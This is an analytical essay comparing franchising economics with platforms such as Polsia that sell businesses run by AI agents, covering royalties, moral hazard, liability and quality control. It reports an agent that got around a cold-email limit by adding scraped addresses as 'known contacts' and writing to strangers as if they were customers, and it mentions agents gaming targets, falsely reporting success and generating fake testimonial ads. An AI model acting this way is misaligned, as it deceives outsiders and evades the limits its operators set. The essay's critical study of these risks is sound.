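# Franchising as a Model for Overseeing Platforms That Mass-Produce AI-Run Businesses

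## What these platforms sell, and what a franchise is

Polsia is an American online platform that creates small businesses for paying customers and runs them with AI agents. These agents are software systems, built on an AI model, that take actions such as sending email, buying advertisements and changing code. The customer owns the business and keeps most of its revenue. Ben Cera, whom some newspapers call Ben Broca, launched Polsia in December 2025 and runs it without employees. Several other companies sell much the same service.

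The nearest long-studied arrangement is franchising, in which a company such as a restaurant chain licenses its name and its way of doing business to people who open and pay for their own outlets. Economists have tried to explain why chains share revenue and control with these owners as they do, and courts have had to decide who pays when a customer is harmed at an outlet. Both have assumed that a person runs the outlet. An AI-run firm is a business in which AI agents have taken over most of that person's job, making most of the daily decisions and doing most of the work. Thousands of these firms may depend on the same software.

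### Polsia's product and price

A new customer needs little more than an email address. Cera described the steps in Mixergy's *Is Polsia a $250M Scam?*, a podcast interview from May 2026. Before the customer pays anything, an AI agent searches the web for information about them, comes up with a business idea that suits them, does market research, picks a company name and web address, opens a mailbox, posts about the idea on Twitter and puts up a landing page, a single web page that advertises the product. Cera conceded that the pages look alike. He said he could have the agent ask people about their taste first, but then fewer of them would try the service.

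Polsia charges customers about $50 a month after a free trial. In early 2026, when the price was $49, Cera told users of Product Hunt, a site where makers present new products, that the subscription included a web server, a database, an email address, $5 a month of access to outside software services, and one task by the AI agents every night. Customers also got five credits a month for extra tasks on demand, plus ten more in the first month, and each credit covered one task regardless of difficulty. Polsia also takes 20% of the revenue from the customer's business, which comes in through the payment service Stripe Connect. The customer keeps the rest and, by Cera's account, owns everything the agents build.

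In Mixergy's *This AI generates $689K* (March 2026), Cera explained that what he calls a CEO agent reviews the state of the business each night and picks the next job, which may be engineering, marketing or customer support. A specialised agent then does it. The engineering agent has a server, a code repository and a database. The marketing agent has a Twitter account, an email address for writing to strangers and a Meta advertising account. The owner then gets an email covering the work done, the plan for the next day and the general state of the business, Cera told Fortune (2026). Owners can reply with instructions, but the cycle continues if they don't.

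Advertising costs extra. The owner presses a button and sets a budget, starting at $10 a day. An agent then writes the pitch, generates a video of somebody recommending the product, and uploads it to Meta. It checks the results daily and tries new videos when the old ones do badly. Mixergy's host played one of these videos in the March interview. In it, an AI-generated man says that he runs a heating and air-conditioning company and used to hate dealing with marketing agencies.

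### How large Polsia is

In the May interview, Cera said Polsia had a revenue "run rate" of $10 million, meaning its revenue over the last 30 days multiplied by twelve. In March the run rate was almost $800,000. He said about half of all customers leave in the first month and about half of the rest in the second, so perhaps 25 of every 100 who start paying remain after two months. Polsia still attracted investors, announcing that May that it had raised $30 million at a valuation of $250 million, as Chowdhry reported in *Polsia*.

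An anonymous critic who posts as NotOnKetamine read Polsia's public data on 22 May 2026 and published less flattering numbers on an openly hostile web page, *$30M for AISLOP*. (Polsia is "AI slop" spelled backwards, which Cera has confirmed he meant as a joke.) The critic counts 118,683 companies created, of which 7,437, or 6.3%, were active, and calls the rest dead. "Dead" is too strong, because the sign-up produces a "company" before anyone pays, and many of the 118,683 were probably never more than a landing page that somebody looked at once. Cera had already told a Product Hunt user, who wondered how 488 companies could have started in a single day, that those were people going through the sign-up.

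The critic also calculates that if Polsia lost 48% of its customers each month, only 0.04% of today's customers would remain after a year, and concludes that Polsia's lasting revenue "rounds to $0". The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out new customers and applies the loss rate of a product's first months to a whole year. The customers most likely to leave usually do so early. Cera said he did not yet have enough data to go beyond the second month.

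The critic's breakdown of revenue is more useful. Of the annualised $9.70 million, subscriptions made up 47.8%, one-off packs of tasks 20.3%, advertising budgets 19.9%, hour-long "boosts" 8.2%, and payments connected with the customers' own firms 3.7%. Cera put advertising lower, at 10 to 15% of revenue. Cera has presented the 20% share as central to the deal, because it means that Polsia does well when its customers do. On these figures, the share can have brought in at most 3.7% of revenue. Polsia made most of its money by selling tools and computing to people who hoped to have a business, few of whom had earned much from one.

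By the end of July 2026 the platform had 10,000 paying customers and was on track to take in $10 million that year, according to The Currency's *The Rise of Million-Dollar Companies With Just One Employee*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. This figure is better than the May run rate because it covers a calendar year rather than one good month multiplied by twelve, though it is still partly a forecast. It also means new customers had at least made up for those who left. Cera still had no employees. He relies on outside startups for the agents' infrastructure, such as their browsers and email, and on lawyers for advice on moderation, but nobody at Polsia does the job of a restaurant chain's area manager.

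### NanoCorp, Naïve and Skyfall AI

Polsia's rivals divide up the work and the money differently. NanoCorp, also a team of one, offers to create a company from a single written instruction. Y Combinator's *NanoCorp*, its listing with the startup investor, promises an agent that "maximizes revenues while trying to avoid bankruptcy with no human intervention". The listing is advertising copy and is little evidence of how the product performs, but the goal it states covers only revenue and survival. Under that goal, damage to anyone else would count only if it threatened one of them.

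Naïve, a company of eight people, sells infrastructure for both new and existing firms. A customer describes a new business or connects an existing one's customer database, code base or online shop, and Naïve supplies what it calls AI employees. According to Y Combinator's *Naïve*, these have their own bank accounts, email addresses and login credentials, and they sign up for tools, pay for services and file documents "as themselves". Because an existing business can hand over only part of its work, it is harder to say where an AI-run firm begins. Locus Founder is closer to Polsia's model but takes a much smaller cut. According to its announcement on Y Combinator's site, it charges $50 a month plus 5% of profits above $1,000 a month. Excluding subscription fees, a firm with $3,000 of monthly revenue and $1,500 of profit would owe Polsia $600 and Locus $25.

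Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup, buys and keeps businesses, and has no customers of this kind. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reported in November that the company's network of AI agents was running three small digital businesses, with a human owner who sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. One of the three had increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%, another was still 3% below its level at purchase, and the last was too new to judge. Skyfall supplied these results itself, and three firms are too few to generalise from. A mishap that Stanciuc describes may be more instructive. During a routine website update, a growth agent assigned the job to an engineering agent, which sent it back. The two kept passing it back and forth because neither took responsibility and one lacked the access to make the change. The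 system later changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes.

Skyfall takes both the profits and the losses of its firms, much as a restaurant chain does with the outlets it owns. Cera has considered something similar, a fund through which Polsia would own firms itself, but in March he said he was concentrating on customers.

### What makes a business a franchise

A franchisor licenses a brand and a business method to a franchisee, who runs an outlet, or unit, as a separate business. The franchisee normally pays an initial fee and then a royalty, which is a share of the unit's revenue. Emerson (2022), in *Franchisors in a Jam*, counts more than 3,200 franchisors and about 750,000 units in the United States. Franchised businesses have long accounted for at least a third of US retail sales.

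The law has no single definition of a franchise, but Emerson finds three usual elements. The first is a brand, meaning that the franchisee's business is substantially associated with the franchisor's trademark and so need not build a reputation from nothing. The second is a fee for the right to operate. The third is that the franchisor shapes the business in some way, though jurisdictions disagree about what this requires. Some American states look for a marketing plan that the franchisor prescribes. Others, including New Jersey, require a "community of interest", which exists when a franchisee must invest heavily in goods or skills that would be of little use outside the franchise. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, asks whether the franchisor has a "significant degree of control" over the franchisee's method of operation. Emerson notes that the phrase remains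 unclear. A long list of standards and manuals may be enough to meet it, as may a right to inspect the franchisee's books.

The parties' own label does not decide whether an arrangement is a franchise. In *Safe Step Walk-In Tub Company v. CKH Industries*, the contract stated that there was no franchise, but the court still examined the facts. These included one party's power to require changes to the other's business model, to set minimum sales, and to end the agreement if the other failed to complete mandatory training.

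Polsia charges a fee. It also appears to exercise control, since its own agents write the code, send the email and place the advertisements, which goes well beyond handing over a manual. Cera would dispute this. In May he called Polsia a platform and a tool, and compared it with Shopify, which hosts online shops for merchants and has no say in what they sell. The comparison works for an owner who gives the agents detailed orders every day. But Polsia's selling point is that the owner can stay away, and the comparison fails for an owner who reads the nightly email and leaves the rest to the software, because a Shopify merchant still has to choose the store's next marketing campaign.

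The brand is the element of a franchise that is in doubt here. A Polsia firm has its own name, and its customers may never have heard of Polsia. But new firms get web addresses ending in polsia.app, their sales email went out from the same domain, and their posts on Twitter came from an account that Cera had set up. In May he was planning to move sales email to domains that the owners buy, which would weaken the link further. It is unclear whether a court would see a substantial association in a web address. A restaurant chain polices its units largely because a bad meal at one puts people off the others. A platform whose name the public hardly sees has less of that reason to police the firms on it.

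### Delegation, hidden effort and harm to outsiders

Economists describe such arrangements as a principal handing a task to an agent. Problems arise when the two want different things and the principal cannot see how well the work is going. Lawyers use "agent" more narrowly, for a person or company that acts on another's behalf and under the other's control, and whose actions can bind the other to a contract or make the other liable. An AI agent is neither a person nor a company, so it cannot be a legal agent, though the platform behind it might be.

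In a franchise, the franchisee does most of the hard-to-observe work, such as cleaning the kitchen, and the franchisor cannot easily tell from a distance whether it has been done. On Polsia these positions are largely reversed, because the platform does the daily work and the owner cannot easily check it.

Either way the result can be moral hazard, the tendency to take too little care or effort when someone else bears part of the cost and cannot observe it. Cera said in May that as customers' software grew more complicated, tasks for which he charged about a dollar began to cost him $30 to $50 each in fees for AI models. If, for example, a careful piece of engineering costs the platform $40 and adds $100 to a firm's revenue, the owner and the platform together gain $60. But the platform's 20% share is only $20, so it loses $20 on the task and has a reason to use a cheaper model or a shorter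 run. Cera says the owner can see every task and its output on a dashboard, but someone without technical training will find it hard to tell thorough code from code that will break next month. The risk of losing a subscriber gives the platform a reason to do better work, but half of all customers are gone after a month, so the future fees at stake may not be large.

Owners have their own reasons to be lax. In March Cera described the worst case for a customer as losing three months and a few hundred dollars. That may well be right for the owner, but it leaves out external harm, which is damage to people who have no part in the bargain between platform and owner and whose losses appear in neither one's accounts. Polsia has already produced two examples, the recipients of unwanted sales email and the viewers who believe the man with the air-conditioning company. Sharing revenue does not protect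 these people, because a platform that takes 20% of every sale earns the same from a deceptive sale as from an honest one unless somebody complains.

The law usually responds to harm by making someone pay for it. The obvious candidate is the business that did the harm, but small businesses are often judgment-proof, meaning they have too few assets to pay. Most of Polsia's firms have never earned a dollar. The sign-up steps that Cera listed also don't include registering a legal company. Without one, the owner is personally liable for the firm's debts, but that helps a victim only if the owner has money. Victims therefore look to the larger company behind the small one. It may be vicariously liable, which means legally responsible for harm that someone else did because of its relationship to them. One ground for this is actual agency, where the larger company controlled the wrongdoer. Another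 is apparent agency, where it led the victim to believe that the wrongdoer was acting for it. Apparent agency matters in franchising because, as Emerson observes, customers seldom know the difference between a franchisor and a franchisee. It is a weaker argument against a platform that customers have never heard of, but actual agency may be a stronger one because the platform's AI does the work.

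The comparison below uses Polsia as its model of an AI-run firm. Other platforms may work differently. Under Naïve's arrangement, for instance, an established business might make many of its own decisions and investments.

| | Franchised restaurant | Company-owned restaurant | AI-run firm on a platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it | The franchisee | The chain | The customer who pays the platform |
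| Who makes daily decisions | The franchisee and its managers, within the franchisor's standards | A manager on the chain's payroll | The platform's AI agents, unless the owner steps in |
| Who invests | The franchisee, who pays for most of the premises and equipment and an initial fee | The chain | The owner, with about $50 a month and any advertising budget; the platform pays for the shared software and for computing that the fee does not cover |
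| Who can shut it down | The franchisee; also the franchisor, by ending the licence on grounds that the contract allows | The chain | The owner, by cancelling; also the platform, which holds the servers and accounts and can halt a firm directly |
| Whose name the public sees | The chain's | The chain's | The firm's own, often with the platform's name in its web or email address |

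## Who should own each firm and share its revenue

A restaurant chain can open a new outlet under a salaried manager or let a franchisee own it. If it franchises, it gives up most of the profit from a business it designed. Economists have two main explanations for why chains do this: it raises money, and it gets the person running the outlet to work hard. For a platform whose software does most of the work, the two explanations lead to different answers about who should own an AI-run firm and how much of its revenue the platform should take.

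### Capital or motivation

The older explanation for franchising is that a young chain often can't borrow enough to build hundreds of outlets, so it has franchisees pay for them. Caves and Murphy argued along these lines in 1976. Paul Rubin replied two years later that franchising would be a poor way to raise capital. Someone who puts their savings into a single restaurant may lose them if it fails, and will want a high return for taking that risk. The chain could raise the money more cheaply by selling the same people shares in all its restaurants, because one bad location would then cost each investor very little.

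Rubin thought that chains franchise to motivate the person running the outlet. Michael and Bercovitz (2009) explain in *A strategic look at the organizational form of franchising* that the chain has to delegate local decisions either way, and that neither an employee nor a franchisee wants exactly what the chain wants. But the employee draws a salary, perhaps with a bonus, while the franchisee has a right to the outlet's profit after royalties and other expenses. If the kitchen gets dirty and customers leave, the franchisee loses profit, whereas a salaried manager may lose nothing for months. The chain can therefore supervise a franchisee less.

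Brickley, Dark and Weisbach (1991) add in *An Agency Perspective on Franchising* that many large publicly traded companies also franchise. These companies can raise capital in other ways, so a shortage of capital can't be the whole reason for franchising.

The franchisee's money does matter, though partly for Rubin's reason. In *Financial Constraints and Moral Hazard*, Fan, Kühn and Lafontaine (2016) studied 934 chains that began franchising between 1984 and 2006. Franchisees often borrow against their homes to open an outlet, so the study used housing wealth in the areas where each chain was likely to expand. They estimate that a 30% fall in that wealth delays a chain's first franchise by about four months and leaves the chain with about 9% fewer outlets five years after its founding, counting both franchised and company-owned ones. In their explanation, a franchisee with a house at stake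 works harder to avoid default, and a chain that can't find such people has less reason to franchise. The effect was larger in businesses with more employees, where the franchisee has more people to supervise.

Fan and colleagues note that this pressure is especially useful in an outlet's early years, when there is often no profit to motivate anyone. Nearly all of Polsia's firms are at that stage, but their owners have put in only about $50 a month and perhaps an advertising budget. An owner who loses interest can cancel the subscription without losing a home.

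### Where chains franchise and where they don't

If Rubin was right, chains should franchise most where supervision is expensive. Brickley and Dark tested this in 1987 with data from a selected group of franchising companies, and Lafontaine and Slade (2013) list the results alongside those of later studies in *Incentive and Strategic Contracting*. Chains were more likely to franchise units that were farther from the office that monitored them, and less likely to franchise units that needed a large initial investment. The second finding fits poorly with the capital explanation, since a chain short of money should most want someone else to pay for its most expensive units.

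Lafontaine's 1992 study compared business-format franchisors, which supply a complete way of running the business as well as a brand, across all sectors. Franchisors with outlets in more states, whose inspectors therefore had to travel more, franchised a larger proportion of their units. The proportion was smaller among franchisors that gave franchisees more weeks of training, already had more outlets, or had spent a larger part of their existence without franchising. These last three characteristics are rough measures of how much the franchisor itself contributes to a unit's success.

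Other researchers found the effect of distance among Taco Bell restaurants in northern California and western Nevada. According to *Control Modes in International Service Operations*, service firms also franchise more in foreign countries that are far away or culturally unfamiliar, where monitoring costs more. But chains may also franchise distant outlets to use local knowledge, because a head office knows less about a remote town than the people who live there. Kalnins and Lafontaine found in 2004 that fast-food chains tend to give a new restaurant to a franchisee who already runs one nearby, in an area with similar residents. Both explanations are probably true of restaurants, but they need to be separated for AI-run firms, because software could remove the cost of supervising from a distance without giving the platform any local knowledge.

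Petrol stations are a closer comparison. Lafontaine and Slade point out that some station operators repair cars, sell tyres and check oil, while others sit in a kiosk and take payment. Studies of stations in Massachusetts, in Vancouver and across the United States all found that oil companies were more likely to hand over a station to its operator if it had repair bays. They tended to keep the kiosks, where the operator's effort made less difference to sales. An owner on Polsia who only reads the nightly email does even less than a kiosk cashier.

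Chains also own more of their outlets when the franchisor contributes more. Stanford's Graduate School of Business (2005) reported that Hertz owned 66% of its car rental outlets and Dollar 2%, while Pizza Hut owned half of its restaurants and Shakey's 7%. The economist Kathryn Shaw attributed the difference to brand value. A company that has spent heavily on its name wants to control quality directly, because a franchisee may be tempted to cut corners and rely on the name to bring in customers. The temptation is strongest at places such as highway restaurants, where few diners return.

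### Sharing revenue when both sides work

If only the franchisee's effort mattered, and risk were no concern, the chain could charge a fixed fee instead of a royalty. The franchisee would keep every further dollar and so have the strongest possible reason to work. Chains rarely do this. The usual explanation is that the franchisor also has work to do, such as advertising, improving the product and policing other units, and the franchisee can't easily see whether it does it. With moral hazard on both sides, both need a stake in the result. *Double-Sided Moral Hazard and the Nature of Share Contracts* (Bhattacharyya and Lafontaine, 1995) shows that a simple fixed percentage of revenue can be the best contract in this situation.

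A short version of the model, which Lafontaine and Slade also use, shows how the percentage depends on who does the work. Suppose that a unit's revenue is

a·e + b·s

where e is the operator's effort, s is the franchisor's effort, and a and b measure how much revenue a unit of each brings in. Effort costs each party half its square, e²/2 for the operator and s²/2 for the franchisor, so every further bit of effort costs more than the last. The franchisor takes a royalty r, a fraction between 0 and 1, and the operator keeps the remaining 1 − r.

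One more unit of effort earns the operator (1 − r)a and costs e, so the operator stops at e = (1 − r)a. The franchisor likewise stops at s = rb. For the two of them together, e = a and s = b would be best, but each works less than that because the other takes part of the proceeds. A higher royalty gets more effort out of the franchisor and less out of the operator. The total surplus, meaning revenue minus both parties' costs of effort, comes to

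a²(1 − r²)/2 + b²(1 − (1 − r)²)/2.

Raising r slightly changes this at the rate b²(1 − r) − a²r. The gain turns into a loss where that expression equals zero, so the best royalty is

r = b²/(a² + b²).

If the operator's effort is twice as productive as the franchisor's (a = 2, b = 1), the best royalty is 20%, which is the rate Polsia charges. If the franchisor's effort is twice as productive as the operator's (a = 1, b = 2), the best royalty is 80%. The second case looks more like an AI-run firm whose owner mostly stays away. For such a firm, s stands for whatever the platform puts into it, including better AI models, longer runs and more checking of the results.

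| Whose effort is more productive | Platform's share | Operator's effort | Platform's effort | Revenue | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's (a = 2, b = 1) | 20% | 1.6 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| The platform's (a = 1, b = 2) | 20% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| The platform's (a = 1, b = 2) | 80% | 0.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| The platform's (a = 1, b = 2) | 100% | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2.0 |

A platform that does most of the work but takes only 20% of the revenue puts in a quarter of the effort it would at 80%, and the surplus is 43% smaller. In the last row, the platform owns the firm outright. The customer then puts in no effort, but that effort was worth little, so the surplus is only 5% below the best possible.

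These numbers are invented, but the formula can also show how productive the owner's effort must be, relative to the platform's, for a given royalty to be best. A 20% royalty is best only if the owner's effort is exactly twice as productive as the platform's. Locus Founder takes 5% of profits above a threshold, and for that share to be best, the owner's effort would have to be more than four times as productive as the platform's. That seems unlikely, since Locus Founder offers to run the business.

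The best royalty depends only on the ratio of a to b, so it doesn't change if both double as a chain becomes better known. This is consistent with what franchisors do. Most offer every new franchisee the same terms, and Lafontaine and Slade report that these terms show no regular trend as chains age or grow. When units differ, chains mostly leave the royalty alone and change which units they franchise, keeping ownership of those where a strong incentive for the operator would achieve little. Polsia also charges everyone 20%, whether the customer is a podcaster with thousands of listeners or someone who let the software choose the business. But unlike these chains, it has no company-owned firms, though the fund that Cera has considered would supply some.

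### Fees, risk and other omissions

The model has no monthly fee. In a single deal, a fixed payment moves money between the parties without changing how hard either works, so an 80% royalty is less extreme than it sounds. In the example where the platform does most of the work, raising the royalty from 20% to 80% lowers the owner's gain from 0.96 to 0.66 and raises the platform's from 0.24 to 1.44. The platform could then cut its fixed fee by any amount between 0.30 and 1.20, and both would be better off than at 20%. It might even pay a customer for bringing an idea.

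A subscription that the customer can cancel does give the platform a reason to do good work. Cera said in the earlier of his two Mixergy interviews that if no business on the platform made money within three months, everyone would leave. He described the arrangement as working roughly at cost in exchange for the 20%. But he was speaking in late February, when most firms were a few weeks old and the most successful was earning about $50 a month. Polsia's 20% of that was about $10, while the subscription was $49. Even with its best firm, Polsia therefore had more to gain from keeping the subscription for another month than from the royalty. Owners can also buy extra tasks, but the price depends on the number of tasks, so the platform has no reason to take more care over each one.

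The model also leaves out risk. An operator who dislikes risk wants a smaller share of an uncertain revenue, so adding risk to the model raises the best royalty and favours company ownership. But in most of the studies that Lafontaine and Slade collect, chains franchised more in riskier sectors. The two economists suspect that franchising is partly the cause of the higher risk, because franchisees know their local market and have good reason to respond to it, which makes their sales vary more than a salaried manager's. Risk may matter less on Polsia, where an owner who skips advertising can lose little more than the subscription fee.

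Nor does the surplus include losses to outsiders, such as the recipients of unwanted email.

### When software does the operator's job

A franchisee works hard because they keep the profit from their own work. On a platform, the owner keeps 80%, but AI agents, which receive no share, do most of the work. Raising the owner's share to 90% would not make the agents write sales emails more carefully. Ownership can still motivate the owner, but the quality of the daily work depends more on the agents.

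Franchisors have faced a similar problem with absentee owners. Brickley found in 1999 that they restrict passive ownership more often where franchisees could easily benefit from the chain's reputation without contributing to it. Polsia, by contrast, markets passive ownership as a convenience.

Cheaper observation weakens the case for franchising further. Lafontaine and Slade explain that if a company could observe effort at no cost, it wouldn't need incentive pay, because it could offer a salary for full effort and nothing for less. In practice, it can inspect the work directly, for instance by visiting a kitchen, or infer effort from sales, but both methods are imperfect. A company is more inclined to run its own units when it can observe the work well, and more inclined to pay by results when sales closely reflect effort.

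For an AI-run firm, both considerations favour company ownership. Every firm runs on the platform's servers, where the platform can record each email and code change, so a firm in another country is no harder to inspect than a nearby one. Revenue, meanwhile, is weak evidence of how well the agents worked. If a three-week-old firm has earned nothing, the agents may have done poor work, or the idea may have been hopeless from the start. A restaurant chain can learn much more from a sudden fall in one restaurant's weekly revenue from its usual $20,000 to $12,000.

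Records of work don't necessarily show its quality. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns that monitoring may fail when AI agents make decisions that people can't interpret, at high speed and large scale. This is a reason for the platform to supervise better, since the owner usually has less information and technical skill, but it doesn't restore the franchisee's incentive.

The arrangement therefore resembles a company-owned chain with unusual shareholders. Chains watch their salaried managers much more closely than their franchisees, as Jeffrey Bradach documented in the 1990s, because the managers don't depend on the outlet's profit for their income. AI agents don't either, so a platform should expect to supervise them at least as closely as a chain supervises its own employees. Selling the firm to a customer doesn't replace that supervision. Skyfall AI keeps the firms its agents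 run, so it at least bears the whole loss itself when supervision fails.

Platforms most likely sell firms rather than own them because customers supply the capital, an explanation Rubin rejected for restaurants. Thousands of business ideas need computing and most will earn nothing, but customers are willing to pay for the attempt. If Polsia owned all the firms, it would have to cover the computing costs from the few that succeeded. Rubin argued that franchisees would demand a high return for concentrating their savings in one outlet. That objection is weak when the stake is $50 a month and the customer may enjoy trying, so the capital explanation fits these platforms better than it fitted the large restaurant chains. But it only explains who pays, and customer funding gives nobody a new reason to be careful.

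### What owners still contribute

This argument goes too far if owners bring something that software lacks, as some plainly do. While talking to Cera, the host of Mixergy noticed a Polsia firm sending emails about a tool for finding cheap Teslas, apparently meant for car dealers. Cera had never heard of it and guessed that a dealer had built it for their own use. A platform with thousands of firms is unlikely to know what a car dealer needs, and the dealer might not share that knowledge without owning the result. Cera also expects owners who already have an audience to find customers more easily. One early customer, who had no technical background, had been about to pay a software agency $30,000 but used Polsia heavily instead.

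In the model, such owners have a high value of a, and a 20% royalty may be about right for them. But many others contribute far less. Cera said that 30 to 40% of users choose an option called "Surprise me" and let the software pick the business. He said these customers often get better results because they are less attached to the idea and don't micromanage the AI. He gave no figures for those results, and a founder who sells automation has a motive to believe this. If he is right, some of the owners' effort harms their businesses, and a larger share of revenue would encourage more of it.

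Cera has also tried to make the software challenge its customers' requests. When an owner asks for another feature, it may reply that the firm has no users and should work on marketing first. This is often good advice, but it also steers the customer towards advertising, which Polsia sells. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for platforms, advertisers and others whose interests an AI agent may serve while it appears to work only for the user. They observe that ordinary users can do little to customise a commercial system beyond writing instructions for it. An owner therefore directs the firm through software that somebody else designed, and may be unable to tell whose interest a recommendation serves.

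Franchising was meant to secure supervision, but even a knowledgeable owner of an AI-run business usually contributes something else. The car dealer can use knowledge of the trade to choose the product and perhaps correct it now and then, but can't know from this whether last night's emails went to people who had asked not to receive them. A franchisee who is in the restaurant all day provides both local knowledge and supervision, and the chain gets both by giving up the profit. On a platform, a share of revenue can still buy the knowledge, but the supervision has to come from somewhere else.

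### Incentives for software

Another reply is that AI agents could have incentives of their own. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) develops this idea in the most detail, treating a long-lived AI agent somewhat like an employee. The rewards are changes to what the agent can do, such as a stronger AI model, more computing for each task, more memory or wider permissions. Su doesn't assume that software has feelings or wants money. To count as an incentive, a reward must be something the principal can set and the agent can observe, and it must depend on verified results and influence the agent's decisions. Su shows that verification matters because if an agent gets a bonus for reporting success and nobody checks, its best policy is always to report success.

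Su also ran an experiment with two AI models and 60 tasks whose results a computer could check, for a total of 240 runs. Adding persuasive language about incentives to the instructions had no detectable effect on success. Giving the agents more resources raised the success rate on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. In a separate simulation, a full system of rewards and audits cut the rate at which agents gamed their targets from 33.3% to 11.5%. But Su had written the agents' response to rewards into the simulation, so this result can't show whether real agents would respond.

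The experiment with real models supports the more modest conclusion that the agents did better because they had more computing to work with. The royalty model counts that computing as the platform's effort, s. No one has yet shown that an agent takes more care because it expects a reward. Some of the related research that Su describes does concern a party that responds to money. Saig and colleagues, for example, designed contracts to stop a company that sells an AI service from quietly substituting a cheaper model when customers pay by the amount of text.

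A platform that receives only a share of a firm's revenue has less reason to pay for better work than one that owns the firm. Su calculates that spending 4.8 times as much improves the success rate per dollar only if fewer than 21% of attempts would otherwise succeed, because the success rate would have to rise more than 4.8-fold and cannot exceed 100%. Above that level, each dollar buys fewer successes, but the extra spending can still be worthwhile if a success is valuable enough. Suppose that a hard task normally costs the platform $1. Su's more generous settings would cost $3.80 more and raise the chance of success by 40 percentage points. The owner and the platform together would gain if a success added more than $9.50 to the firm's revenue. A platform that receives 20% of that revenue would gain only if a success added more than $47.50. If it owned the firm, its threshold would be $9.50.

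## How franchisors hold their units to a standard

A franchised restaurant that switches to cheaper meat keeps all of the savings but suffers only part of the damage. Suppose the switch saves it $1,000 a month but disappoints customers, which costs it $500 in profit. Some of those customers avoid the whole brand, which costs the chain's other restaurants $2,500. The franchisee gains $500 while the chain as a whole loses $2,000. Economists call this free riding on the brand.

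Because franchisees keep their unit's profit, they have a reason to work hard, but also to free ride, for example by buying cheaper meat. A salaried manager would gain little from doing that. Lafontaine and Raynaud (2002), in *The Role of Residual Claims and Self-Enforcement in Franchise Contracting*, argue that a claim on profit works well for motivating daily tasks that affect the unit's own sales. For anything that mainly benefits the other units, a chain needs rules and the threat of expulsion.

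AI agents don't keep any of the savings from poor work. But an owner who has them send more sales email gains any extra customers, while every firm that shares the email domain bears the damage to it.

### Manuals, suppliers, inspections and audits

A franchisor's standards start with the operations manual. Some restaurant manuals include photographs showing where each item goes on the finished plate. According to Lafontaine and Raynaud, the contract usually requires the franchisee to follow the manual and lets the franchisor change it. American franchise contracts run for about 15 years on average, so franchisees agree to many rules that the franchisor has not yet written.

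A platform's closest equivalent to a franchisor's rules is the set of instructions and limits it builds into its agents. A franchisee may ignore a rule that costs money, but software can make some rules impossible to break. Other rules have gaps. Polsia limited each firm to two sales emails a day to strangers but set no such limit on replies to people who had written first. In the May interview with Mixergy, Cera said that one user asked how to get round the limit. The agent found addresses online, added them to the list of known contacts and wrote to them as if they were existing customers. Agents working for other firms then did the same.

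Franchisors also control what their units buy. Some once required franchisees to buy supplies from the franchisor, but in 1971 a federal appeals court treated this as tying, or forcing a customer to buy one product to get another. Since that case, *Siegel v. Chicken Delight*, American franchisors that license a whole business method have relied on lists of approved suppliers. A platform has less need for such a list because it provides the AI model, hosting and email itself. An owner can't secretly switch to a worse supplier, but a fault at a shared supplier can affect every firm.

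Franchisors use inspections to catch violations that the manual doesn't prevent, but inspections cost money. Klein (1995), in *The economics of franchise contracts*, reasons that a franchisor will spend more on inspections until an extra dollar reduces the franchisee's possible gain from cheating by only a dollar. A restaurant inspector sees one kitchen on one day, but software could check every email before an AI agent sends it, if the software can recognise a bad one.

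Franchisors audit sales to protect their royalties. Royalties and advertising fees together usually total 6% to 10% of a unit's revenue, so a franchisee who hides $10,000 of sales saves $600 to $1,000. Contracts therefore define which revenue counts, specify how and when to report it, and allow the franchisor to examine the books. Polsia's 20% share makes hiding sales more rewarding, but the platform can see any payment that goes through Stripe Connect, so an owner who wanted to hide sales would have to persuade customers to pay some other way.

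If all this fails, the franchisor can end the contract. *Analysis of contract terms of 14 leading franchise systems*, an appendix to an advocacy filing, concludes that all 14 contracts allow termination "virtually at will", although McDonald's and the tax preparer Jackson Hewitt require repeated violations. The contracts don't show how often franchisors use this right. Every American state also limits the right by imposing a duty of good faith, and some require "good cause" for termination. Klein cites a 1991 study by Brickley, Dark and Weisbach that found less franchising in the states that require good cause, which suggests that chains value the threat of termination.

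A group of more than 1,000 McDonald's franchisees complained to the Federal Trade Commission that rule changes had shifted costs onto them and that the company regarded them as "disposable and easily replaced", Restaurant Business reported. A franchisor can use the threat of replacement to enforce a hygiene rule or to require an expensive refurbishment that mostly benefits the franchisor.

### Contracts that enforce themselves

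Klein explains why franchisors can't rely only on suing franchisees who break the rules. A contract can require a certain number of salespeople, but it can't specify how much energy they should put into selling, so a franchisee may satisfy the measurable requirement while neglecting the rest. Even when the franchisor knows that a franchisee is slacking, it may be unable to prove it in court.

Klein and Keith Leffler had described in 1981 how the prospect of future earnings can keep quality up without any court. A seller who earns more than the bare cost of supplying a good product stands to lose those extra earnings if customers find out about a bad one and go elsewhere. In a franchise, the franchisor monitors quality and can take the earnings away by ending the contract. Economists call such a contract self-enforcing because both sides keep to it out of self-interest.

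For this to work, the future profit that a franchisee would lose has to be at least as large as what they can gain by cheating before the franchisor notices and terminates them. A simplified version treats each act of cheating as a separate gamble. The unit complies when

G < q·V

where G is the gain from cheating, q is the chance that the franchisor catches and terminates the unit, and V is the value today of the future profit that the unit would then lose. V includes only profit beyond what the franchisee could earn elsewhere. Someone who could walk into an equally good business the next day has nothing at stake.

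McDonald's franchisees have had a lot to lose. Kaufmann and Lafontaine (1994), in *Costs of Control*, used financial data to estimate that a new franchisee could expect profits worth $300,000 to $455,000 in 1982 dollars, above a normal return. Klein converts this to between $460,000 and $700,000 in 1994 dollars. These estimates are net of the initial fees and investments, so the future profit at risk is larger once the franchisee has paid them.

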